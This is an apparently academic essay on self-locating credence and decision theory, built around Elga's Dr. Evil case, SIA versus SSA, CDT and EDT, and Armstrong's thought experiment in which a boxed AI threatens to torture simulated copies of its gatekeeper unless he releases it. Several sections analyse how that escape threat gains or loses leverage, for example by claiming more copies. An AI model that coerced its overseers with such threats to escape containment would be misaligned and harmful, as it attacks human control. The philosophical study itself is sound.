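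Builes explains in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* that the metaphysics of time may affect whether copies made later count. Presentists hold that only present things exist. If a possible world contains only what exists at one time, people who live at different times are never in the same world, and the principle doesn't require equal credence between them. This makes no difference to Dr. Evil and Dup, who read the letter at the same moment, or to copies already running beside Dave. It might help Dave against Armstrong's AI, which says it will make its copies only after he refuses. But that help would be odd, since O'Leary could use the same reasoning to ignore the symmetry between 1:00 and 2:00.

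### Whether the proof is circular

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the COMA step assumes what it is meant to prove. They agree that the credence in COMA must match the one in claim 3, but they deny that waking up is irrelevant to the coin toss. The man who wakes up no longer knows who he is, but he has learned that his identity and the result of the toss are correlated.

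How this should affect him depends on how confident he would have been of being Al in TOSS AND DUPLICATION. Call that credence *a*. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads when he wakes up in COMA should be

0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)].

This is 10% only when *a* is one half. If *a* is 0.9, for example, it is 50%. So Azhar and colleagues conclude that Elga gets his 10% only by assuming equal credence from the start. When they emailed him about this, he replied that the argument is not circular if claim 3 is a premise with some appeal of its own. They don't find it appealing, but they accept that reasonable people may differ about an undefended premise. They still think that equal credence is reasonable when nothing favors either hypothesis, and that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

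The 10% figure in COMA has some support independent of the indifference principle. Exactly one person wakes up each time, so if researchers ran COMA on a thousand volunteers, about a hundred of the thousand people who woke up would do so after heads. Someone who knew this and still put heads at 50% would be going against these frequencies only because he felt like the original.

This doesn't show what people should think when *two* of them wake up, and a distinction in Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) helps explain why. Adlam calls uncertainty *superficially* self-locating when it is between centered worlds that belong to different possible worlds. For example, if you wake up without a clock, you don't know what time it is, but some physical process determined when you would wake, and you can base your credences on what you know about that process. Uncertainty is *purely* self-locating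 when all the candidates belong to the same possible world. In Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location*, scientists make seven duplicates of you, each with hair in a different color of the rainbow, and then destroy your body. Each duplicate wonders what color their own hair is, but no process placed "you" in one of the seven bodies, so the duplicates have no odds on which to base their credences.

By this test, the uncertainty in COMA is superficial and the uncertainty in DUPLICATION is pure, so one could accept the 10% in COMA and deny that it settles anything about DUPLICATION. But this has a strange result. A man who is 90% confident of being Al while both are awake should put heads at 50% if he alone stays awake, even if the other man was awake for only a second. If the other man had never woken up, he should put heads at 10%. These answers don't contradict each other, but it is hard to see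 why one second should matter so much.

### Whether reason requires any particular credence

Adlam goes further, arguing that no way of dividing credence between such candidates is rationally compelling. Philosophers sometimes defend equal credence on the grounds that the group wins the most if everyone in it bets accordingly, but a bettor need not care about everyone in the group equally. Adlam imagines that scientists make five copies of someone, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each for a year in proportion to its number. The copies then wake up and bet on their own numbers before they can learn anything about their weight. Since they think alike, they all place the same bet. They should bet on 1 if they want to win as many bets as possible, but on 10 if they care about one another in proportion to body mass. Adlam concludes that credences of this kind work as a "caring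 measure", and that no one is rationally required to care about any particular people.

On this view, Dr. Evil may assign zero credence to being Dup, which would just mean that he gives no weight to what happens to Dup. The self-locating threat would then be much like a hostage threat, since it would influence only people who care about whoever is in the duplicate's position.

This seems to leave out what frightens a person in the duplicate's position. The man reading the letter wants to know whether he will be in pain in ten minutes. If he is Dup, he will be, however little weight he placed on Dup's welfare. Adlam can reply that each man is either Dr. Evil or Dup, so only certainty could match the facts, and nothing in the world corresponds to a credence of one half. But this doesn't make it any more reasonable for a man who can't find out which he is to be certain that he is Dr. Evil.

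Builes defends equal credence without relying on the coin argument. We can usually prefer one hypothesis to another because it is simpler or explains more. But "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am Dup" fit the same account of the world, in which somebody occupies each position, so neither can be the better theory. He also points out that anyone whose credences are unequal must disagree with his twin. If Dr. Evil is 90% confident that he is safe, so is Dup. Each thinks the *other* man is probably the one facing torture, and they have the same evidence. A follower of Adlam can say that this disagreement is harmless, as when two people each care most about themselves. But it gives a man trying to work out whether he is in danger a good reason to distrust his confidence.

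### Ignorance without a number

Even if the two men should think alike, it doesn't follow that each should have a credence of one half. Weatherson distinguishes risk from uncertainty, following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each slot a definite probability. Someone wondering whether there will be a European war, one of Keynes's examples, faces uncertainty, because she has no basis for a definite probability. Weatherson thinks that Al faces uncertainty about who he is, and that the indifference principle wrongly turns this ignorance into a precise guide to action.

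Weatherson proposes that Al's credence that he is Al should be a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8 or even 0 to 1. His credence that he is the duplicate can have the same range, so he still treats the two hypotheses alike. On this proposal COMA doesn't support claim 3, because a definite credence can become vague. Weatherson gives the example of Mack, who bets on a six-horse race by rolling a fair die. Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses. At first her credence that the die landed 2 is one in six. Then she learns that Mack won, which means that the die landed 2 only if horse 2 won. She has no idea how likely that was, so her opinion about the die should become just as vague. Weatherson argues that the same happens to Al's opinion about the coin when he wakes up and learns that it landed heads only if he is Al.

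The two cases differ because Horse 2's speed and form, which Jane knows nothing about, affect how often the die would have landed 2 when Mack wins. In COMA, only the coin decides who wakes up, and Al knows the coin's chance. So Weatherson's comparison is less persuasive for COMA than for DUPLICATION, where there is no coin on which to base a probability.

Builes objects that any range between the extremes is arbitrary, since nothing favors 0.2 to 0.8 over 0.3 to 0.7. The least arbitrary range is 0 to 1, but by the usual way of comparing ranges, a person with that range would be no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is Dr. Evil. Weatherson's proposal would also do little to reassure Dr. Evil, who has to decide within ten minutes. If his range is 0.2 to 0.8, he must take seriously at least a one-in-five chance of being Dup, and if it is 0 to 1, he can't rule out any probability of being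 Dup.

### Infinitely many duplicates

Weatherson also argues that the principle gives incoherent results when there are infinitely many copies. In his example, Dr. Evil tells Morgan that he has made infinitely many duplicates of her and written a serial number in invisible ink on everyone's left leg. To treat the numbers equally, Morgan must give each a credence of zero, although she is certain that she has one of them. This violates *countable additivity*, the standard axiom that the probability that one of an endless list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

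Dr. Evil adds that he has made all the duplicates immortal, wipes their memories every fifty years, and writes the number of wipes on their right legs. Suppose the number on Morgan's left leg is 57. Only 58 possible right-leg numbers are that low and infinitely many are higher, so by indifference she should be certain that the right-leg number is higher. But if she supposes instead that the right-leg number is 68, she should be certain by the same reasoning that the left-leg number is at least as high. Whatever number she supposes is on one leg, she should be certain that the number on the other is at least as large. Weatherson finds indifference less plausible than the rule that a person who would reach the same credence whatever she learned should have that credence already, and he would give up indifference to keep the rule.

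Builes would rather give up countable additivity, which he already thinks is doubtful. As a fallback, he offers a version of the principle that applies only to worlds with finitely many candidates. This version is enough for blackmail cases, since neither a lab nor a computer can hold infinitely many victims.

The fallback doesn't cover another of Weatherson's cases, in which the number of copies is almost certain to be finite. Dr. Evil rolls a die and will torture Odysseus if it lands 6. Otherwise he lets Odysseus go, makes two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and rolls again for both. He keeps doubling the number of people each round until he rolls a 6, then tortures everyone in that round. Any particular Odysseus faces a one-in-six chance of torture. But the last round contains more than half of all the Odysseuses who ever lived, so by indifference each should think he will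 probably be tortured.

But the conflict arises only if Dr. Evil can keep doubling without limit. If he has to stop after a fixed number of rounds, he can't both keep everybody's chance at one in six and guarantee that he will torture more than half. A blackmailer with limited resources would have to stop at some point, so the conflict casts more doubt on whether the principle holds everywhere than on its use in Dr. Evil's case.

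### What counts as evidence

Elga assumes that if two people's experiences feel exactly alike, they have the same evidence. Many philosophers disagree. On Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence depends on what he knows, and people whose experiences feel alike can know different things. If you know that you have hands, your evidence rules out your being a handless brain, even though the brain would feel just as sure. Dr. Evil might likewise say that he knows he is on the moon and that this rules out his being in a lab on Earth.

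Weatherson doesn't consider this objection devastating, because it would persuade only people who already accept such a view of evidence. Builes avoids the dispute by restating the principle to cover all predicaments compatible with one's evidence, whichever view of evidence is correct.

Dr. Evil also has a harder time claiming this knowledge than you do. You have no particular reason to think that there is a brain whose experiences match yours, whereas people who never lie have written to tell him that another man has exactly his memories and his view of the moon. Even if he keeps his knowledge after reading the letter, he cannot tell from the inside that he has kept it. Dup would claim the same knowledge just as firmly, and the Force would torture him.

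### A bias against being deceived

A recent alternative to indifference would give Dr. Evil a reason to favor the hypothesis that he is the original. It comes from a problem in cosmology. Some theories predict that the universe contains vast numbers of *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance, have a random experience, and last only a moment. If most of those who share your evidence are Boltzmann brains, indifference requires you either to reject the theory or to believe that you are massively deceived. A well-supported theory on which most people like you are simulations would force the same choice.

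Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, explore a rule they call Center Bias, under which a deceived person's predicament gets less credence than an undeceived person's in the same world. They argue that many explanations of why we may trust our senses justify only trust in oneself. For example, you can't inquire into anything without assuming that you are not massively deceived, but you can do so while thinking that other people are. (Dogramaci and Schoenfield, two of the four, argued in 2025 that indifference has absurd consequences. The group now says that those arguments give no new reason to reject it.)

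They represent the bias with a discount factor. If the factor is 0.1, a deceived person's predicament gets a tenth of the credence of an undeceived person's. If Dup counts as deceived, Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup falls from 1/2 to 1/11. The rule also conflicts directly with claim 3. A man who wakes up in COMA and discounts the duplicate should have about 53% credence in heads, although he knows its chance was 10%.

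Dogramaci and colleagues find other problems with the rule. Suppose you are about to open your eyes and know that you will see a wall that looks red, with a tiny chance that trick lighting makes it look that way. You are not deceived while your eyes are closed, but once you open them, you are deceived if the lighting is a trick. The discount then applies, and you become more confident that the lighting is normal, even though you have seen only what you knew you would see. You could even choose to open your eyes in order to become more confident. In another case, one version of the rule makes someone about 65% confident that a fair coin *will* land heads, because heads would lead to the birth of a deceived person. A different version avoids that result by starting with some probability that one never exists.

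It is also unclear who counts as deceived. If someone presses a button labeled "red light" and a white wall then looks red to them, they are not deceived in any sense that matters. Dogramaci and colleagues consider counting people as deceived when the beliefs they ought to have are inaccurate, but this would be circular, because the rule is supposed to determine what they ought to believe.

The problem is especially serious for Dup, because the Force has told him the truth. He is badly deceived if he remains certain that he is on the moon, but if the letter makes him take seriously the possibility that he is in a lab, he is hardly deceived and there is little reason to discount him. So we can't use the bias to decide how confident he should be without first deciding that in some other way. Dave's copies are in the same position if the AI honestly warns them.

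### What is left without strict equality

Suppose the bias is justified all the same, and let *d* be the weight of each copy's predicament compared with the original's. The credence of being a copy is then *Nd*/(1 + *Nd*):

| Weight of each copy (*d*) | One copy | A thousand copies | A million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (indifference) | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 99% | 99.999% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
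| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 50% |

A blackmailer who can make more copies can therefore overcome any fixed discount. If there are a million copies, Dave would have to give each one about a hundred-millionth of the weight he gives the original to keep his credence in being a copy below 1%. Dr. Evil has only one duplicate, so a weight of about a hundredth would keep his credence below 1% unless his enemies made more.

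A milder departure from equal credence hardly weakens the threat, even with one copy. The philosopher Jim Pryor suggested to Elga that Al's memories might still be some evidence that he is Al, so his credence in heads when he wakes up in COMA should be slightly above 10%. If it were 15%, then in TOSS AND DUPLICATION he should be about 61% confident that he is Al, which still leaves a 39% chance that he is the duplicate.

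The target is safe from the self-locating threat only if his credence that he is a copy is zero or extremely close to zero. It could be that low if his memories or knowledge settled who he is, or if Adlam is right that he may choose his credence freely. Otherwise, even a small credence matters when the penalty is severe. If Dave thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a copy and will be tortured for a thousand years if he refuses, his expected loss from refusing is equivalent to ten years of torture.

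## From the chance of being a copy to a choice

Even if Dave is nearly certain that he is a copy, he still has to decide what to do. Elga says that what Dr. Evil should do depends on what he should believe and on how his beliefs and values together should guide his action. Nearly all of the paper is about the first question, and Elga deals with the second in a sentence, concluding that Dr. Evil should surrender "to avoid the risk of torture". Whether that follows depends on what Dr. Evil stands to lose, how sure he is that the duplicate exists, and whether he thinks the choice is his alone.

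### The causal calculation

As before, *T* is the loss from one copy's torture and *C* is the loss from releasing the AI. If we count every other result as zero, Armstrong's second sentence gives Dave these payoffs:

| Who is choosing | Yields | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The original | −*C* | 0 |
| A copy | 0 | −*T* |

Let *p* be Dave's credence that he is a copy. If he follows CDT, he asks only what his own act would bring about. Yielding does harm only if he is the original, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing does harm only if he is a copy, so its expected loss is *pT*. He should yield if

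*pT* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If he is sure that the copies exist and thinks he is equally likely to be any of the *N* + 1 people, then *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) and 1 − *p* = 1/(*N* + 1). Multiplying both sides by *N* + 1 gives

*NT* > *C*.

Dr. Evil has one duplicate, so he should surrender if torture would be worse for him than giving up his plans. Dave, with a million copies, should yield even if releasing the AI is a hundred thousand times as bad as being tortured.

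The hostage threat has the same threshold, because a man who knows he is the original and cares about each copy as much as himself also compares the copies' total suffering, *NT*, with *C*. *N* is the number of victims in his calculation and the odds of being a victim in the selfish man's. The AI's second sentence therefore gives it as much leverage over a selfish man as it already had over an altruist. It may have more over the selfish man, because he includes in *C* only what a freed AI would do to *him*.

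This calculation assumes that the copies are already running, as in Alexander's version. If the AI makes them only after the original refuses, a follower of CDT may be unable to decide. As he leans toward yielding, he becomes more confident that there will be no copies and that he is the original, so yielding looks like the worse choice. But if he then leans toward refusing, he becomes more confident that he is a copy about to be tortured, and yielding looks better again.

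### Doubt that the copies exist

In *The Hour I First Believed*, the listener is most likely a copy "if it's telling the truth", and Dave may well doubt that the AI is. Let *q* be his credence that the copies exist, before he considers that he might be one of them. How high *q* should be depends on what the AI can and would do, which is a separate question. Philosophers have argued for decades about two standard ways to get from *q* to *p*, using a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty.

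Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which researchers toss a fair coin and then put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday however the coin landed. If it landed tails, they then give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and they wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is. *Halfers* think her credence in heads should be 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. *Thirders* think it should be 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

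The halfer's answer follows from the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA). Under SSA, a person keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world, then treats herself as a random member of some group of observers in that world, called the *reference class*. The thirder's answer follows from the *self-indication assumption* (SIA). Under SIA, she treats herself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist, so worlds with more observers get more weight.

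For Dave, the world with copies is like tails. It contains *N* + 1 people who see what he sees, and the world without copies contains one. Under SIA, the two worlds get weights of *q*(*N* + 1) and 1 − *q*, which add up to *qN* + 1. The copies account for *qN* of this, so

*p* = *qN* / (*qN* + 1).

Under SSA, with a reference class limited to people who see what Dave sees, the world with copies keeps its credence of *q*. Dave divides this equally among the *N* + 1 people in it, so

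*p* = *qN* / (*N* + 1).

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work through a small case in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor flips a coin and simulates the agent once if it lands tails, so *q* is 1/2 and *N* is 1. They give the agent a 1/3 chance of being the simulation on the thirder's approach and 1/4 on the halfer's, which matches both formulas.

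Under the causal rule with SIA's *p*, Dave should yield if *qNT* > *C*. This is again the threshold for an altruist facing the hostage threat, now with doubt included. With SSA's *p*, he should yield if *qNT* > [1 + (1 − *q*)*N*]*C*. When *N* is large, this is nearly the same as *qT* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which does not depend on *N*.

Suppose Dave thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the AI is running a million copies, and that releasing it would be a hundred times as bad as being tortured. Then *q* = 0.001, *N* = 1,000,000, *T* = 1 and *C* = 100:

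| | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Credence of being a copy (*p*) | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss from refusing (*pT*) | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Expected loss from yielding ((1 − *p*)*C*) | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| What a follower of CDT should do | Yield | Refuse |

Under SIA, the AI can make Dave yield by claiming more than 100,000 copies, provided that the bigger claim doesn't lower *q*. Under SSA, bigger claims hardly help. With a single copy, the torture would have to be 199,900 times as bad as it is in the example to make Dave yield. With a million copies it would still have to be 99,900 times as bad, and no larger *N* would bring the figure below that. If Dave reasons this way, the AI has to make its story more believable or the punishment worse to make him yield.

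### Why indifference does not settle the matter

Elga's indifference principle applies only to predicaments in the same possible world, so it doesn't settle which formula to use. A world in which the AI is running a million copies is a different world from one in which it is bluffing. The principle requires Dave to divide his credence equally among the people in the first world, and both formulas do this, but it doesn't determine how much credence that world should get in total.

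Elga's coin argument doesn't help either. In TOSS AND DUPLICATION two people wake up however the coin lands, and in COMA one person does. Since the number of observers never depends on the coin, SIA and SSA give the same answers throughout. (In the 2000 paper that introduced Sleeping Beauty to philosophers, Elga did defend the answer of 1/3, but he needed a further argument to get there.)

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the case of the *presumptuous philosopher*. Physicists are about to run an experiment to find out whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the larger universe almost certain. Dave would be reasoning in much the same way. Under SIA, his credence that the copies exist rises from 0.1% to 99.9% because the AI mentioned a million of them, but it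 would have risen only to about 1% if the AI had mentioned ten. It is strange that Dave should find the AI's claim more believable when it involves more copies.

SSA has a strange consequence too. Suppose Dave gets proof that he is the original. His credence that the copies exist returns to its initial 0.1% under SIA, but under SSA it falls from 0.1% to about one in a billion. Under SSA, then, finding out where he is gives him overwhelming evidence about what is on the AI's hard drive. Similarly, a halfer who learns that it is Monday should raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, although she knows that the coin is fair.

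SSA's answer also depends on the choice of reference class. As Armstrong notes, its answers in small cases move toward SIA's as the class grows. If Dave considers himself a random member of a class that also includes the eight billion other people on Earth, then readers of this threat are about a million times as common in the world with copies as in the world without them. Reading the threat therefore favors the world with copies by about a million to one, and his credence that he is a copy comes out at 99.9%, as it does under SIA. The effect levels off only when the copies greatly outnumber everybody else. So the reassuring figure of 0.1% requires a narrow reference class, and it is hard to say why Dave should use that class and not another.

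Counting how often each kind of reasoner is right doesn't settle the dispute either. Suppose a thousand boxed AIs each threaten a different person, and only one of the AIs is really running a million copies of the person it threatens. Then 99.9% of the threats are empty, but 99.9% of the people reading a threat are copies. Both counts are correct, and the disagreement is over which one should guide a reader's credence.

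Thirders often point out that a halfer who follows CDT will accept bets that together are certain to lose her money. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) attributes this loss to CDT, since a halfer who follows EDT can turn down the losing bet. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) questions what Beauty should maximize. If she maximizes the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected payoff per awakening or per experiment, the bets she makes before the experiment are consistent with those she makes during it, and nobody can exploit her. These arguments all depend on how Beauty accounts for what her other self will do, which a follower of CDT treats as fixed.

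### When the copies choose together

A follower of EDT doesn't treat the others' choices as fixed. If Dave surrenders, that is evidence that everyone who thinks as he does, including the original, also surrenders.

Suppose he would care about the real world even if he were a copy. Then yielding is bad news whoever he is, because it means that the original has yielded too and the AI is free. He loses all of *C*, not just (1 − *p*)*C*. Refusing still loses *pT*, so he should yield only if

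*pT* > *C*.

This makes the threat much weaker. Since *p* can't be greater than 1, a man who thinks that releasing the AI is worse than his own torture should refuse no matter how many copies there are. In the example, *C* is a hundred times *T*, so he should refuse under both SIA and SSA. The case for yielding under CDT and SIA was that he was probably a copy, and a copy's surrender causes no harm outside. But if everyone who reasons this way surrenders, the one man who can release the AI will release it.

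*C* is 320 billion years of life, using the earlier figures for a freed AI that kills everyone. Suppose Dave gives his own pain no more weight than other people's and ignores the other copies. Even if he is certain that he is a copy, a thousand years of torture outweighs that loss only if one year of it is worse than losing 320 million years of ordinary life.

A copy remembers Dave's family and presumably wants them to be safe, even though he will never meet them. But Armstrong points out that identical people can have different preferences when those preferences involve words like "my". Two nationalists who believe in "my country right or wrong" are on opposite sides if they live in different countries. If Dave cares about *his own* surroundings, wherever they turn out to be, then a copy doesn't care what happens outside the box. In that case, Dave's expected loss from yielding is (1 − *p*)*C*,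 as before, and EDT gives the same answer as CDT.

If Dave cares about all the copies, the calculation changes again, because his refusal is evidence that every one of them refuses and suffers. If he follows EDT and uses SSA, his credence that they exist is still *q*, so he expects a loss of *qNT* from refusing and should yield if *qNT* > *C*. A follower of CDT who uses SIA has the same threshold. Armstrong observes that the two combinations generally lead to the same decisions. Dave's case shows that this is because both reasoners count the copies, the first in the consequences of his choice and the second in his credence that he is one.

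An altruistic Dave would have made the same comparison, between *qNT* and *C*, if he had known beforehand that he might face this threat and had chosen one answer for himself and all his copies. Cooper and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Piccione and Rubinstein. When an agent's choice is connected to the rest of the world only through exact copies, the policy that looks best in advance is always one that a causal reasoner can follow if he is a thirder.

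Someone who follows EDT and also uses SIA counts the copies twice. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2017) gives a simple example. At each awakening, Beauty chooses Left or Right. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 each time she chooses it if the coin landed tails. Before the experiment, always choosing Left has an expected value of 2.5, and always choosing Right has an expected value of 2. But an evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she chooses Right because she counts the second awakening in both her credence and the payoff.

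Dave could make the same mistake. Suppose releasing the AI is a hundred thousand times as bad as one copy's torture, so *C* is 100,000. In advance he would want to refuse, because the expected loss from refusing, *qNT*, is only 1,000. But if he first uses SIA to become 99.9% confident that the copies exist, and then attributes the torture of all million to his refusal, he expects refusing to lead to a loss of 999,000, so he gives in. To avoid this mistake, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs CDT with a generalized form of thirding, and EDT with a generalized form of a halfer's rule.

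### Whether a copy's choice is idle

A popular reply to Armstrong's story is that a copy can't release the AI, so only the original's choice matters. Since the AI can't torture the original, Dave should act as if he were the original and refuse.

In the payoff table, a copy's answer makes no difference outside the box, but it determines whether the AI tortures *him*. His choice therefore matters if he is afraid of being tortured. The reply is right only for someone who cares solely about the outside world, because his *T* is zero.

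Newcomb's problem offers a contrast. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, so a participant couldn't tell whether he was real or the simulation. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real participant's box. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if he gives each possibility a credence of one half, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both, even under CDT.

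But a simulated participant never gets to spend the money, and his choice affects only the real participant. He has a reason to take one box only if he cares about that person. If he cares only about his own fate, he may as well decide as if he were real. The choices of Dave's copies, by contrast, affect only the copies themselves, so the popular reply would suit a selfish participant in Newcomb's problem much better than it suits Dave.

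A better argument for refusing is that even if Dave is a copy, and his refusal neither releases nor protects anyone, it is evidence that the original is refusing too. The choice then depends again on comparing *pT* with *C*. On this argument, the torture still counts, and Dave would be accepting the risk of it for the sake of the world outside.

### Torture whatever the copy answers

One reply on LessWrong, the forum where Armstrong's story appeared, proposed a harsher threat in which the copies can no longer escape torture by agreeing. The AI says that if the listener refuses, it will create several million simulated beings, put each through a conversation like this one, and torture them whatever they answer.

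A selfish follower of CDT can ignore this. If he is simulated, his choice makes no difference to what happens to him, so *T* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If he is the original, yielding leaves him worse off by *C*. So he should refuse, however likely it is that he is simulated.

EDT gives a different answer because yielding is evidence that the listener isn't simulated, even though it can't rescue him if he is. The AI creates the simulated beings only if the original refuses. So if the listener refuses, he knows that the original did too, since he is either the original or a being created because the original refused. He is then almost certainly one of the millions awaiting torture. If he yields and the simulated beings are perfect copies, then the original yielded, the AI created no copies, and he is safe. He should yield if *pT* > *C*, where *p* is his credence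 that he is simulated, given that he refuses.

Under FDT and UDT, Dave also has some reason to yield when the beings are perfect copies. The original's answer is the output of Dave's decision procedure, so on these theories Dave's choice determines whether the copies ever exist. As with any hostage threat, an altruist has a reason to yield even under CDT, because if he is the original, his refusal causes the torture of millions.

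The new version is closer to Armstrong's than it looks. On a strict reading, Armstrong's AI also makes its copies only after the original has refused, so if the copies are perfect, every one of them will refuse too. The AI has promised to spare any copy who yields, but none will, so both threats lead to the same torture. A selfish follower of CDT treats them differently only because he considers what would happen if a copy yielded.

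The reply also suggested that the simulated beings needn't resemble the original at all. They could be Ewoks or smurfs, so the AI wouldn't need a brain scan. This weakens the threat more than its inventor allowed. Elga's principle no longer applies, since the beings' experiences don't feel alike, and they may not decide alike either. Suppose there are a million of them, and that they and the original choose independently, each with an even chance of refusing. A listener who refuses is almost certainly simulated. For one who yields, there are two possibilities:

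- The original yielded, and the listener is the original.
- The original refused, and the listener is one of about 500,000 simulated beings who yielded.

Under SSA, with everyone who receives the threat in the reference class, his credence of being simulated is 1/3. Yielding is still evidence that he isn't simulated, but it no longer guarantees it. Under SIA, the 500,000 count in full, so his credence is about 99.9998% whether he yields or refuses. His answer is then no evidence about whether he is simulated, so a selfish listener has no reason to yield.

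FDT should also leave such a listener unmoved if the original is a stranger who decides in some other way, because the listener's decision doesn't determine what the stranger did. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* makes a similar distinction in presenting an earlier theory of his. That theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but gives the same answer as CDT in Solomon's Problem, where a hidden condition makes people more likely to perform a certain act and also causes them harm. Avoiding the act would be evidence of not having the condition but would not prevent the harm.

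The same LessWrong reply describes a consequence of EDT that many people will take as an objection to it. Suppose you own a computer that can simulate millions of people who are deciding, as you are, whether to switch it on. You program it so that each of them soon receives a billion dollars. Switching it on is evidence that you are one of them, so under EDT you should switch it on and expect the money. Anyone who finds that absurd should also doubt that yielding to the AI is a way to avoid having been simulated.

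### Deciding without a credence

Armstrong thinks that the dispute between SIA and SSA may have no answer, and that a person can decide what to do without settling it. His *anthropic decision theory* uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, what the person values, and the fact that identical people will decide alike. He calls this last fact a *linking*, a restriction on which combinations of choices are possible. This linking is self-confirming, because identical agents who all believe it do decide alike. Under the theory, an agent should adopt such linkings with others who would do the same, and then choose whatever has the highest expected value given them.

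At each awakening in his main example, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total winnings of her awakened selves, her expected gain from buying at £*x* is ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should pay up to two thirds of a pound. If she cares about their average winnings, the gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so she should pay up to half a pound. A Beauty who cares about the total therefore bets like a thirder and one who cares about the average bets like a halfer, though they agree on the facts and neither needs to assign a probability to its being Monday.

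Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A *physically selfish* person cares about one particular body, and a world without it is worth nothing to him. A *psychologically selfish* person ignores his copies when they exist alongside him, but if only one person with his mind exists, he counts that person as himself. In Armstrong's example, the physically selfish person bets like a thirder and the psychologically selfish person bets like a halfer.

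We can apply this to Dave with the same figures as before, so that there is one chance in a thousand of a million copies, and *C* is a hundred times *T*. Everyone with his mind yields or everyone refuses:

| What Dave cares about | Expected loss if all refuse | Expected loss if all yield | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total loss to everyone | 1,000 | 100 | Yield |
| The average loss among people with his mind | 0.001 | 99.9 | Refuse |
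| Keeping the AI in its box, and nothing else | 0 | 100 | Refuse |
| Himself, psychologically | 0.001 | 99.9 | Refuse |
| Himself, physically | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Yield |

(In the second, fourth and fifth rows, *C* is a loss to the original alone.) The physically selfish Dave yields because he doesn't know which of the million and one possible bodies he has. Only one is the original's, so the loss from yielding is very unlikely to fall on him.

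The single-minded Dave in the third row can ignore the copies, because torturing them doesn't help or harm his cause. In Armstrong's example, by contrast, the stakes are money, and someone devoted to a cause bets like a thirder because every copy's winnings go to the cause.

An altruist who yields in this way still thinks the AI is almost certainly bluffing. He isn't being presumptuous, because he yields only on the grounds that a small chance of a million victims outweighs what he would lose by yielding. This removes what seemed strange about SIA, though it leaves him open to Pascal's mugging, since the AI can always claim to have more copies. Armstrong treats the presumptuous philosopher similarly. The philosopher should bet at even odds if he is selfish, and accept enormous odds only if he cares about all the other philosophers who will win or lose the same bet.

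The results for selfish agents are less secure than the others. They require the extra principle that people should decide alike in any two situations with the same possible linked choices and payoffs. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could object to this principle because it seems to build evidential reasoning into the theory. He also doubts that selfishness is a stable idea, since an agent who could change his definition of it would have a motive to do so. Whether Dave opens the box depends on whether he cares about his body or about whoever has his mind, a question he has never faced in ordinary life because the two have always gone together.

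## Whether the threatener could and would carry it out

The calculations so far take *q*, Dave's credence that the copies exist, as given. To estimate it, he has to ask whether a boxed AI could and would make copies of him. He also has to ask whether the AI would really torture a copy who refused, a question that is easy to miss in Armstrong's story because the AI there is trustworthy. Let *s* be his credence that it would, if the copies exist. His expected loss from refusing is then *psT* instead of *pT*. If *s* is one in a thousand, his expected loss is only *T*/1000 even if he is sure that he is a copy.

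### What the AI could learn about Dave

Armstrong's AI has talked to Dave for only twenty-three seconds, in which a fast typist might send it thirty words. A perfect copy would need Dave's childhood memories, sense of humor and opinion of his boss, and he can't have conveyed much of that in thirty words.

Even a long written record of a person would leave out most of the information needed to specify the state of their brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. They call such a model a *simulation* because it matches a person's outputs without reproducing what causes them. An *emulation* reproduces the brain's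 internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, so it would either find the real memory or report that there was none.

The AI might have read Dave's emails as well as what he has typed to it, and it presumably knows a lot about people in general. It would still be guessing at most of his past.

The threat can work even if these guesses are badly wrong, because a copy has no original to compare himself with. If the AI invents a man who grew up in Leeds with two sisters, the man will remember that childhood. He may then wonder how an AI that has seen only thirty words from him could know about it, and conclude that he is real. So when Dave has the same thought, it isn't much evidence that he is real.

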